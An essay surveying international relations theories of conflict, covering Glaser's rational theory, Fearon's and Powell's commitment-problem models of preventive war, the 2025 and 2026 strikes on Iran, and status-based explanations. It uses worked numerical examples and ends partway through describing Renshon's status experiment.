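Schweller explains conflict mainly by what states want, while Waltz looks to the conditions they all face. Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) combines the two and adds what states know about each other. Glaser tries to work out which strategy a rational state should choose, given its own motives, its material situation and its information about its adversary's motives. Anarchy is the same in every case, so any difference in the best strategy has to come from these variables.

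Glaser had been developing this theory since the early 1990s. His 1992 article on military strategy argued that a state's forces have political as well as military effects, because they can change an adversary's basic goals and its view of the defender's resolve. Glaser thought that analysts who overlooked these effects recommended the wrong forces and left their states less safe. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), he considered states that want only security. Waltz had argued that such states tend not to cooperate under anarchy because they fear that others will cheat. Glaser combined Waltz's picture of the international system with Jervis's work on the security dilemma and concluded that cooperation, or even unilateral restraint, could be the safest course for a self-interested state. Copeland (2011) calls this position "contingent realism" and treats the 2010 book as an extension of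 it.

### The three variables

A state's motives determine what it would gain from success, and its material situation determines what it can achieve. Power here means a state's resources for building military forces, relative to its adversary's. In GW Research, Glaser called it a grave mistake to consider only power, because some countries are much easier to defend than others. An ocean makes a country harder to invade, and nuclear forces let it retaliate against a much richer enemy. The security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and the forces that protect a state add little to its ability to invade. Scholars disagree about how well anyone can measure these conditions.

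Information determines how a state interprets its adversary's power. In 2011 Glaser pointed out that the United States worried much more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's existing arsenal, because Americans were confident that Britain wanted only security.

The lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War may be another example. Some realists had expected the other major powers to unite against a state so much stronger than they were. The political scientist William Wohlforth explained their failure to unite by power alone, arguing that the American lead was too large for balancing to work. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, added that the Europeans were confident the United States did not want to control their continent. A more unified Europe would have had the resources to match the United States, and the American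 lead would probably not have discouraged Europeans who feared American control. China was less confident of American aims and had no good partner, so it built up its own forces. This contrast fits Glaser's explanation, although China, unlike Europe, also had a dispute with the United States over Taiwan.

### How much trust cooperation requires

Some invented numbers can show how the variables work together. Suppose a security seeker has to choose between competing with its neighbour, by building up its forces, and cooperating, by holding back. Competing yields a payoff of 5 whatever the neighbour is like. Cooperating yields 8 if the neighbour is also a security seeker, because both avoid an arms race, but only 1 if the neighbour is greedy and takes advantage. If *q* is the probability that the neighbour is a security seeker, the expected payoff from cooperating is

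8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q*.

This is greater than 5 when *q* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

Suppose that new weapons make attack easier, so a greedy neighbour could do far more damage to a state that cooperated. If exploitation yields −6 instead of 1, the expected payoff from cooperating becomes 14*q* − 6, and the state should cooperate only if *q* is greater than 11/14, or about 79 per cent. A state that put *q* at 70 per cent would have cooperated before the new weapons and would compete afterwards, even though its motives and its opinion of its neighbour had not changed.

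A change in information could have the same result without any new weapons. At the original payoffs, a state would switch to competition if an alarming incident lowered its estimate of the chance that its neighbour was a security seeker from 70 to 50 per cent. If defence were so easy that being exploited still yielded 4, the state would need to put that chance at only 25 per cent to cooperate.

The example overstates the value of competing because it ignores the security dilemma and gives competition the same payoff against both kinds of neighbour. If competing yielded only 3 against a security seeker and still 5 against a greedy state, the original threshold would fall from 4/7 to 4/9. Glaser criticises the standard realist view partly because it neglects how cooperation can reduce fear.

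His examples include two decisions about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which essentially banned defences against missiles. Such defences would have threatened each side's ability to retaliate, and so to deter an attack. But both countries sought greater security by deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. American land-based missiles became more vulnerable as a result. Glaser argues that both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed these weapons.

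### When a security seeker should expand

Glaser holds that even war, a much bigger step than building up forces, is under some conditions a security seeker's best strategy. The land it seizes has to add more to the state's safety than the state loses by fighting and by alarming others.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a border province would add 6 to a state's safety because its hills are easy to defend. Fighting for the province would subtract 3, and other states would respond by arming and forming alliances, which would subtract another 4. The state would end up 1 worse off, so a security seeker should leave the province alone. But if the neighbour was almost certainly greedy and already arming as fast as it could, taking the province might provoke little further reaction. If the loss from others' hostility fell to 1, the state would gain 2 by expanding.

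Expansion therefore makes most sense for a security seeker when attack is easy, the land provides a better frontier or resources it can turn into military strength, and the neighbour is likely to attack anyway. The state must also be strong enough to win and have no easier way to get the same safety through arms, alliances or agreements. If defence is easy, the state needs the land less and would find it harder to take. If the neighbour probably wants only security, an invasion might turn it into an enemy.

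A state can also become less safe if its actions convince others that it is greedy. Glaser gives the example of the American "pivot" to Asia under President Barack Obama, which moved more US forces to the region as China's military grew. China believed the forces already there were enough for their stated purposes, so it took the increase as a sign of hostility. A state runs the same risk if it takes a whole province when a few hilltops would be enough for its defense.

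Glaser accepts the structural theorists' claim that fear can cause conquest without greed, but he denies that anarchy generally pushes major powers into competition. How often it does so depends on how often attack is easy and how often states have good reason to suspect each other.

### A greedy state in the same position

A greedy state with the same forces, neighbour and information might choose differently. Suppose it valued the province's mines at 3. If expansion would leave a security seeker 1 worse off, it would leave the greedy state 2 better off, so the greedy state would accept the loss of safety.

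Learning that a neighbour wants only security also affects the two kinds of state differently. A security seeker then has less reason to arm, while a greedy state may see an opportunity, particularly if the neighbour has few weapons. Glaser notes that states with greedy motives tend to act aggressively even when they are certain that their adversary seeks only security. Reassuring a greedy state about one's intentions may therefore reduce its fear without making it peaceful.

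Strong defences can hide the difference between the two kinds of state. If mountains or a better army reduced the net gain from taking the province by 3, the greedy state would lose 1 by attacking and would stay at home, as the security seeker does. It would still want the mines and might attack if the defences weakened.

### Opponents that are both greedy and insecure

Glaser thinks states that are both greedy and insecure are especially hard to manage, because a policy that addresses one motive can aggravate the other. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the province, that an opponent attacks if the value of the prize itself (*g*) plus the value of the safety it adds (*s*) is greater than the cost (*c*). The table gives invented numbers for four policies.

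| Defender's policy | *g* | *s* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave forces as they are | 4 | 3 | 6 | Attack, since 7 is more than 6 |
| Add forces that could also invade | 4 | 7 | 9 | Attack, since 11 is more than 9 |
| Withdraw forces | 4 | 0 | 3 | Attack, since 4 is more than 3 |
| Add forces suited only to defence | 4 | 4 | 9 | No attack, since 8 is less than 9 |

If the opponent were greedy but felt secure, *s* would be zero and either buildup would deter it. If it were insecure but not greedy, *g* would be zero and the defender could safely withdraw its forces. The mixed opponent attacks whether the defender builds up or withdraws, unless the defender can make an attack less worthwhile without adding much to the opponent's fear.

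Fear can make war more likely. Glaser notes in his 1992 article that insecure states are less willing to compromise in disputes, tend to use more confrontational tactics in a crisis and have more reason to start a preventive war.

Despite these risks, Glaser does not rule out offensive forces. Some defenders have no effective alternative, and offensive forces do not always increase the opponent's insecurity. If neither side can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, a verified arms control agreement might still help by assuring each side that the other is not about to start a buildup. But such agreements are harder to reach when attack has a large advantage, because cheating is then more dangerous.

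The defender's policy can also affect who holds power in the opposing state. Glaser suggested in 1992 that a shift in the domestic balance between hard-liners and moderates could matter more than whether individual leaders learned anything. Threats from abroad usually help hard-liners. Moderates might answer that their own state's earlier belligerence provoked the threats, but Glaser doubted that they could sustain this argument for long unless the defender soon reciprocated their restraint.

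A government may not have to determine its opponent's motives before choosing a policy. Glaser observes that the same policy can suit an opponent known to be both greedy and insecure and an opponent that might be one or the other. In both cases the defender wants to deter attack while causing as little fear as possible. But if the opponent's misperceptions are so severe that war is unavoidable, Glaser would have the defender give priority to preparing to fight, even if this harms relations.

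### Advice on Russia and China

In his June 2024 article *Fear Factor*, Glaser suggests that Russia may be a mixed state that invaded Ukraine both because it believed Ukraine should be part of Russia and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. Analysts dispute the evidence for each motive, so their policy advice differs. If Russia was greedy and secure, NATO should have expanded further and strengthened its forces, whereas if Russia was only insecure, NATO's expansion helped to cause the war.

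On the mixed reading, Glaser thinks the West probably never had a good option. Giving up NATO expansion might have delayed the invasion, but a stronger Russia might later have attacked out of greed alone. Admitting Ukraine to NATO would have made Russia less secure. In 2008 NATO promised that Ukraine would eventually join, but left it outside in the meantime. To Glaser, this appears to have been "the worst of both worlds", since it may have frightened Russia without doing enough to deter it. In the table's terms, NATO may have raised *s* without raising *c* enough.

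Glaser also considers that NATO may itself have been a greedy actor, in the technical sense, because it wanted to spread democracy and extend Western influence. In that case, Russia could have been insecure without a security dilemma between two sides that wanted only safety.

He is more optimistic about the United States and China, at least where their homelands are concerned. The Pacific makes it virtually impossible for either to invade the other, and both can maintain nuclear forces that would survive an attack. In 2011 he judged the prospects for peace "quite good" and warned both governments, especially the American one, against reading too much into each other's military growth.

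Taiwan is the exception. China considers the island part of its territory, so its officials see unification as a matter of security, not greedy expansion. Whether China would be a security seeker here under Glaser's categories depends on whether Taiwan already belongs to it, which is the point in dispute. For the same reason, purely defensive weapons do not solve the problem. Even weapons that could only repel an invasion would threaten China's aims, because they would make Taiwan harder to coerce and might encourage it to declare independence.

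Glaser concludes that the United States has only bad options. It can strengthen its commitment to Taiwan and risk a major war, or end its commitment to use force and perhaps invite an invasion. He had written in 2011 that Washington might need to consider revising its policy. In a July 2024 podcast interview for the Cato Institute, *Security Dilemmas, Great Powers, & International Order with Charles Glaser*, Glaser (2024) discussed how the United States could trim undesirable commitments.

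Glaser's more recent work focuses on nuclear weapons. MIT's *Faculty and Researchers* lists a 2026 article with Alexander Downes on how effectively nuclear threats force concessions, and a forthcoming defence of the theory of the nuclear revolution, according to which secure retaliatory forces greatly reduce states' need to compete for safety. His optimism about China depends partly on that theory, since he counts nuclear weapons among the main reasons the United States and China can each protect their homeland.

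### Objections to the theory

The journal Security Studies held a symposium on Glaser's book in 2011. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, set aside his doubts about the offense-defense balance and whether states can signal their intentions, and judged the theory on its own terms. He mainly objected that Glaser had written "a theory of what states should do", while great powers have often done something else. In Mearsheimer's view, Glaser could not explain this behaviour or say how governments might come to follow his advice.

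Glaser's own case studies give the objection some force. He concluded that three big arms races were mistakes: Germany's naval race with Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan's with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. He argued that each decision reduced the state's own security and that better alternatives were available. The international environment can hardly explain these decisions if it favoured different ones.

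Still, Mearsheimer overstated the point when he wrote that Glaser conceded the theory had little explanatory power. In GW Research, Glaser said he meant it to help explain the past as well as guide policy, and in the book he applies it to the end of the Cold War and to Hitler's attempt to dominate Europe. His 2003 essay had also responded to the general objection by arguing that if a state chooses badly, a theory of rational choice can identify the better option, and a theory of mistakes can explain why the state did not take it. Mearsheimer himself described one such theory, in which Jack Snyder traces reckless expansion to political systems where powerful interest groups trade support for each other's projects.

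This division of labour is reasonable, but it could make Glaser's theory too easy to defend. The theory's supporters can count a case as a success when a state behaves as the theory recommends, and call any other behaviour a mistake. To avoid this, a historian needs separate evidence of error, such as warnings leaders ignored or military estimates they had reason to distrust.

Another objection is that Glaser takes motives as given, so his theory cannot explain why a state is greedy. Glaser accepted this in 2003 and suggested that a more complete theory would add a layer to explain motives. But his 1992 article had treated an adversary's basic goals as something the defender's policy could change. If policy can change them, or if Rendall is right that competition favours states with expansionist beliefs, motives are not independent of the other variables over long periods. In that case, Glaser's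 method works best for a single decision, when a government's aims are more or less fixed.

Some critics have also asked whether a theory that includes information about motives is still realist. Glaser replied in 2003 that uncertainty about motives is an essential part of the security dilemma, and that rational states that wanted only security would compete only if they faced that dilemma. The dispute is partly about labels, but if Glaser is right, a purely structural explanation of conflict already depends on what states believe about each other.

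Other contributors to the symposium questioned how widely the theory applies. Copeland raised two groups of arguments that start from Glaser's rationalist premises but might limit the theory's generality and empirical value. The title of Schweller's contribution, "Rational Theory for a Bygone Era" (Ohio State University, 2026), suggests that the theory suited an earlier age. Glaser titled his reply "Defending RTIP Without Offending Unnecessarily", using the book's initials (*Articles, Essays, & Columns*). He had faced a similar charge in 2003, when the editors of the Review of International Studies suggested that realism had lost its relevance. He answered that it was not hard to imagine a revived Russia competing with the West again in two decades, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

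Mearsheimer also objected that the first states to take Glaser's advice would still be surrounded by reckless powers, which might attack even when it made no sense to do so, and that their allies might fail to help in time. He argued that a rational state in this position should try to become the strongest power, take risks to gain more strength and seriously consider preventive war against a rising rival. It might also be able to expand more easily than usual, because reckless states would be bad at uniting against it.

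Much of this is consistent with Glaser's theory. If a state thinks its neighbours are likely to exploit restraint, whether from greed or recklessness, the chance that cooperation will succeed may fall below the threshold, and competition is then the better choice under the theory. The disagreement is largely over how often states are in that position. But expansion is not always the best response to reckless neighbours, since, as Mearsheimer acknowledged, going on the offensive may frighten them into responding even more aggressively.

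## Preventive war and commitment problems

Mearsheimer advises considering preventive war, in which a state that expects to be weaker later starts a war now. This advice leaves open why the two states would not make a deal instead. The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treated this as the central puzzle about all wars. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on the final outcome without fighting.

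In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. If one state had a 70 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $50 to it and $10 to its opponent. The acceptable splits would shift in its favour, but avoiding war would still save the two states $40 to share.

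Neither greed nor fear easily explains why states fight instead of bargaining. A greedy state should prefer to get land by threatening war rather than fighting one, so greed explains its demands better than it explains war. Fearon accepts that anarchy and the security dilemma may foster arms races and competition for territory, but he argues that the usual accounts do not explain why frightened states fail to find a bargain.

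Fearon's argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states, though Hitler may have been an exception. It also assumes that states can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has since made land harder to trade. He attributes this mostly to domestic politics, since little about land itself prevents a compromise.

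He finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that states have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims to the contrary, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

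Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information gives an odd account of some wars. It implies that Britain went to war in 1939 because it did not know how much Hitler wanted and offered too little. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about his aims. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

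### When a declining state attacks

Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as a province's revenue, that is worth 1 in each period to whichever state holds it. Both value a payoff one period away at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is somewhat less than 1. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*). One state is in decline and would win a war with probability *p* now but only *q* later. The winner keeps the prize for good, and war inflicts a one-time loss of *c* on the declining state.

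If the declining state fights now, it expects *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the current period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with exactly what it could get by fighting at the worse odds, which is *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks if

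*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*(*q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*).

Suppose *d* is 0.9, so that the prize is worth 10 in total, *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.5. Attacking now is worth 6.5 to the state. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3, waiting is worth 3.25, so it attacks even though the rising state has offered it everything for now. If its chance will fall only to 0.68, waiting is worth 6.67, so it stays at peace. The state attacks if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.66.

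Raising the cost of war has a limited effect. If *c* were 5, half the total value of the prize, the line would fall only to about 0.61. A higher cost makes attacking now less attractive, but it also lets the rising state demand more later, because its opponent will be reluctant to fight. The declining state would choose to enjoy the prize for one period and then lose all of it, rather than attack, only if *c* were above 6.

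The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state also cannot commit itself to fight later rather than make concessions. If it could, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now.

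In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be invaded. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great influence over the price of oil. Fearon adds that the rising state could prevent such an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain too, which reduced the others' incentive to attack.

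### Powell's general condition

Powell's version depends less on which side is better at bargaining. In his account, the rising state will never accept less than it could secure by fighting after the shift, so it can credibly promise at most what is left over. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what fighting now would be worth to it.

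Suppose the rising state would also lose 0.5 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 6.5 to the declining state and 2.5 to the rising one, which leaves a surplus of 1 out of 10. If the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.3, war in the next period will be worth 6.5 to the rising state, or 5.85 from today's standpoint. The gain of 3.35 is well above the surplus of 1, so no promise the rising state could keep would prevent war. By this test, war is unavoidable only if the declining state's future chance of winning is below about 0.56. Between 0.56 and 0.66, peace is possible if the declining state can bargain for enough of the surplus.

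The same mechanism explains wars that begin because striking first is a large advantage. A state that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward that opponent. Fearon doubted that such an advantage often causes war by itself. He found that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes.

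Powell also questions how Fearon models the losses from war. If war causes a one-time loss and states are patient enough, that loss becomes trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits, so even small shifts in power can lead to war. If war instead permanently destroys a share of the prize, the loss remains large even for patient states. When that share is a fifth and the states are very patient, war requires a shift of more than 25 percentage points. Shifts of that size are much rarer than shifts of four or five points, so the choice of assumption greatly affects how much history the theory could explain.

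### Territory that changes the odds

Sometimes the disputed land is a source of military power. A state that gives up a mountain pass becomes easier to attack, so its neighbour can demand more afterwards. Both states might prefer one small transfer to a war, but the transfer fails because the neighbour cannot commit to making no further demands.

Fearon's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad in a European war. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. They had just seen how he treated the Baltic states. The refusal led to the Winter War, which Fearon believes both sides wished to avoid. He says the commitment problem may have caused or contributed to the war, and he thinks private information also played a part.

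Finland's refusal does not show whether the Soviet Union was greedy or security-seeking, because even a leader who wanted the islands only to protect Leningrad would have had trouble proving that he would ask for nothing else.

Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that limits the argument. If each slice of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger state still expands, but peacefully, taking one slice after another because its neighbour finds each loss no worse than war. War requires a sudden jump in power, as when a single ridge or river crossing changes hands. If war destroys part of the prize, as Powell assumes, the jump has to be large.

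A few small islands seem unlikely to have changed Finland's chances against the Soviet Union by that much. Finland's decision is easier to understand if its leaders expected the demands to grow quickly, or if they wanted a reputation for being hard to subjugate, which Fearon mentions as a reason a small state may fight a losing war.

### Whether either state has to be greedy

Fearon emphasises that the states in his account understand each other's motives perfectly and "are not ineluctably greedy". But both value the prize. If the rising state had no use for it and would never demand it, the declining state could keep it in peace, which would be worth 10 to it, compared with 6.5 for attacking. If both states were content with what they had, and certain to remain so, neither would have a reason to start a preventive war.

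To this extent the theory supports Schweller's claim that conflict needs a state that wants more. However, that state need not be the one that attacks. If the declining state already holds the province and attacks only to avoid losing it, its victim is the state that wants more.

The theory does not have to assume greed if states value the prize only for safety. Two security seekers might both need the same mountain pass, much as each state in Jervis's example needed the larger army to feel safe. How often this happens depends on whether states can find ways to be safe at the same time.

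Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) instead emphasises uncertainty about the future. In his theory, a great power that is militarily strong but expects a deep and lasting decline may start a major war even if the rising state currently wants only security, because the declining state cannot know who will govern the rising state in twenty years or what that state will want. Copeland expects the attacker to be a leading military power, because a weaker state would probably lose. If there are several great powers, the attacker needs a marked advantage over each of them, since it may have to fight more than one. If there are only two, rough equality may be enough.

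The earlier example can be adapted to this argument. Let *r* be the probability that the rising state will want the prize after the shift, and suppose that otherwise it will leave the prize alone. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, waiting is worth

1 + 0.9[10(1 − *r*) + 2.5*r*] = 10 − 6.75*r*.

Attacking is worth 6.5, so the declining state attacks if *r* is above about 52 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning now, attacking would be worth 8.5 and it would attack if *r* were above 22 per cent. This fits Copeland's expectation that strong states start preventive wars, since a state confident of victory will attack on less suspicion.

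Copeland's argument thus allows for war when no state is greedy, provided one might become greedy later. It also revives the disagreement Brooks described over whether states respond to the possibility of an attack or its probability. If the mere possibility were enough, every declining power would have reason to attack. If probability matters, a historian has to find out how likely leaders thought future aggression was and whether they had good grounds.

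Theorists also disagree about how much the disputed prize matters. Jack Levy, who lists Copeland's theory among several that rely on preventive logic, writes that power is the primary issue on the preventive path to war and that specific conflicts of interest are secondary. In Fearon's model, power matters only because of what the stronger state will later use it to demand.

A war fought purely from fear of decline may not lead to expansion, because the attacker could destroy its rival's army or factories and then withdraw. It would have a reason to keep territory if the rival could rebuild, or if the land was the source of the rival's growing strength.

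### The cost of staying armed

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, gives another reason why anarchy is costly even when states are certain of each other's aims. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to deter an attack or take territory, but arms also affect how they settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their forces, but they can't go so low that one of them would find it worthwhile to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

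Suppose a state spends 2 of its income of 10 on arms. It has only 8 left to enjoy in peace, so a war that might end the need for those arms becomes more attractive. Its neighbour then needs stronger forces to deter it, and paying for them makes peace less valuable to the neighbour too. Each state therefore becomes harder to deter as it arms to deter the other. But the states in this model have something to fight over, so the model does not show that security seekers would behave this way.

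Fearon had explored the effects of greed in an earlier draft, *Arming and Arms Races* (2011). In its model, two equal states either build up to a stable level of arms or fight at once because reaching that level would cost too much. In the simplest version, if an attacker needs three times as many arms as the defender to win, both states stop at one unit each, because adding a second would not let either one win. In a richer version, immediate war is more likely if the states value new territory more.

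The draft also pairs a greedy state with a security seeker. The security seeker wants to arm to prevent an attack, while the greedy state has little reason to pay for an army it won't be able to use. On average the security seeker arms more, and Fearon's results suggest that war is not very likely.

Powell describes a related motive for war. A state may attack if it expects to lose more by deterring its opponent forever than by eliminating the threat. A pure security seeker could reason this way, but only if it faced an opponent it had to deter.

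### How common preventive wars are

Writers disagree widely about how often states have started preventive wars for security. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Wolfers doubted that states start preventive wars for security at all. Among the best-known possible examples are Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growth, and Japan in 1941, whose oil supplies were dwindling.

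Preventive war is difficult to test statistically because it depends on what leaders expect, while data on military strength record only what happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) builds a model to forecast states' future power and uses the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. It finds that a state was more likely to start a war against another state as that state's predicted chance of winning a future war between them increased.

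This supports the idea that expected shifts in power contribute to war, but it does not show whether states fight out of greed or fear. A declining state that wants its neighbour's land also has reason to attack before its chances get worse. The study would need evidence of why each state valued victory to tell the two motives apart.

The initial balance of power also matters. *Unfair Fights*, a study of power shifts that states anticipated because their rivals were seeking nuclear weapons, found the greatest risk where a much stronger state faced a weak but rising one. It found no unusual risk between rivals approaching equality, a situation scholars have long considered especially dangerous. The numerical example above gives a similar result, since a state that is more likely to win now has more to gain by attacking early.

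### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Senior Israeli politicians called their attack "preemptive". A preemptive attack responds to an enemy strike that seems imminent, whereas a preventive attack is meant to stop a danger from developing. Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* said the attack was more likely "preventive" under international law.

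According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the two governments argued that Iran was in the final stages of assembling a nuclear device and that this was a "last window of opportunity" to act. Israel kept most of the intelligence behind this claim secret. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argued that the strikes were illegal because Iran had not carried out an armed attack, and that its leaders' threats to destroy Israel did not justify preventive war.

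Other lawyers disputed whether either label applied. An essay in Just Security argued that Israel's attack was better understood, in both fact and law, as a new phase of an existing armed conflict. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law rejected this, arguing that the two countries were not exchanging intense fire on 13 June and that Iran's links to Hamas and the Houthis did not make it a party to their wars.

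The legal dispute does not settle whether the attacks were preventive as political scientists use the term. A state can launch a preventive operation during an existing conflict, and the argument about a last window of opportunity closely matches the logic of "better now than later". If the governments believed that argument, they feared a lasting shift in power and thought that waiting would leave them worse off. But they also pointed to Iran's declared hostility, so the case is weak evidence that a shift in power would be enough to cause an attack without fear of the rising state's aims. Neither attacker took territory in June 2025, so the strikes are little evidence of whether such fears cause conquest.

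The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and reports again differed over the label. DT Next's *Laws blown up* reported that Israel called the strikes "preventive", while TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran* quoted the Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, calling them "preemptive". Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of talks in Geneva and agreed to continue. A deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme would have been the kind Fearon thought could avert preventive war, because it would have restricted the source of Iran's future strength. It would have worked only if Iran's opponents believed that they could verify the limits and that Iran would keep to them.

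## Status, prestige and dissatisfaction with the international order

Bargaining models of war usually treat the prize as something two states could divide, such as a province's revenue, but rank is harder to divide. If two states both insist on being the leading power in Asia, a payment or a new border may not satisfy them. Some scholars think that many attempts at expansion stem from a state's discontent with its place in the world rather than with its safety or wealth.

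Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, follow Deborah Welch Larson and colleagues in defining status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes". A government cannot raise its country's status just by thinking highly of it, because other governments have to share the belief. Status can mean a position in a ranking or membership of a group, such as the great powers. Reputation is a broader term, which Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) use for beliefs about an actor's traits or behaviour, such as how readily it fights.

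### Why states compete for rank

Status is a different source of conflict from fear, because two neighbours can both be safe but cannot both rank first. Greve and Levy call status scarce but not strictly zero-sum, since a club can admit a new member without expelling an old one. But the title of great power would mean little if forty states held it. Two security seekers that could read each other's motives would have good reason to cooperate, whereas the same knowledge would only confirm the rivalry between two states that both wanted first place.

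Status depends on what others believe, so a state that wants more of it has to do something other governments will notice. It can conquer territory, build a fleet, acquire a colony, or refuse to give one of these up. In 1952 British officials advised the cabinet to keep the Falkland Islands because the loss of prestige from abandoning them would far outweigh the money saved. Scholars still dispute whether Germany's naval expansion from 1897 was a bid for status.

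Weapons with little military use are suggestive evidence that states seek prestige. In a roundtable on Jonathan Renshon's book about status (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*), Barry O'Neill gives a Russian example. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a large warhead into an American port. The United States already had no prospect of stopping a Russian missile attack, so O'Neill thinks the weapons probably appealed to Putin for their prestige. Russia might also have wanted insurance against future improvements in American missile defences.

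The ways states earn status change over time. Joslyn Barnhart argues in the same roundtable that influence over African affairs was a mark of the highest rank at the start of the twentieth century, which gave states a reason to press claims there even where they had little material interest. Today, many of the governments whose recognition a state might want would condemn it for annexing land. Some states, such as Norway, seek status through humanitarian work instead. A desire for status therefore leads to expansion only where other states admire expansion, or at least defer to states that achieve it.

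### Renshon's status deficits

Renshon argues in *Fighting for Status* (2017) that because nearly every state wants status, the desire alone cannot explain why some fight and others do not. He looks instead at status deficits, in which a state receives less recognition than it thinks it deserves. States usually compare themselves with a group of peers. Mongolia, for example, may worry about its rank relative to its neighbours, but probably not relative to Britain.

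Renshon argues that fighting can be a sensible strategy for states denied their due place, whereas earlier writers had suggested that such states fight out of frustration. Governments revise their beliefs about another state's rank only occasionally, after a public, dramatic event that is hard to misread. A war is such an event, and it can show that a state is more capable than others had assumed.

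Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, measured status from the network of diplomatic missions. A state scores higher if it hosts more diplomats, especially from states that themselves have high scores. He then estimated the status a state would expect from its other assets, such as military power. In a simplified version, a state that ranks third among its peers in power but eighth in diplomatic recognition has a deficit of five places. He used an algorithm to sort states into communities of peers, so that he could compare deficits within these communities with global ones.

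States with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force. A state's deficit within its own community predicted conflict better than its deficit in the world as a whole. Both starting and winning a conflict seemed to raise a state's status over the next five and ten years, though Barnhart notes that winning added only moderately to the benefit of starting.

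A statistically significant association is unlikely to arise by chance, but it can still be small. Wars are so rare that even if a status deficit doubled the risk of war, most dissatisfied states would still be at peace in any given year. Many militarised disputes involve no attempt to take territory, so the result is only indirect evidence about conquest.

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon himself had described a problem with using diplomatic data to measure status. Two states that come to distrust each other may withdraw diplomats and also become more likely to fight. The data would show a loss of status before the war even if nobody had cared about status. Barnhart adds that starting a conflict may appear to raise a state's status only because dissatisfied states pick fights they can easily win.

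Robert Trager, another contributor to the discussion by Levy and colleagues, questions Renshon's findings about whom dissatisfied states attack. Renshon found that they tend to attack opponents of about equal status, and that these opponents are weaker than the ones satisfied states attack. But a state with a status deficit is by definition stronger than its status suggests, so an opponent of equal status will usually be weaker than it is, whatever the motive for the war.

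### An experiment on the fear of losing status

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning the concern for status at random. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon recruited 77 people from a Harvard programme for senior officials and military officers, and 64 adults from the Boston area with similar backgrounds. Each wrote a short essay about how they might lose standing with their colleagues, how they might gain it, or an ordinary day at work.

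Participants then played a game about war. Each player began with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents apiece. On each turn the player could stop and keep the remaining money, or send up to fifteen soldiers to try to take more land. Capturing the whole island would bring $200. Renshon designed the game so that players lost ground every turn, and nobody won the prize. He measured how much money people wasted before they gave up.

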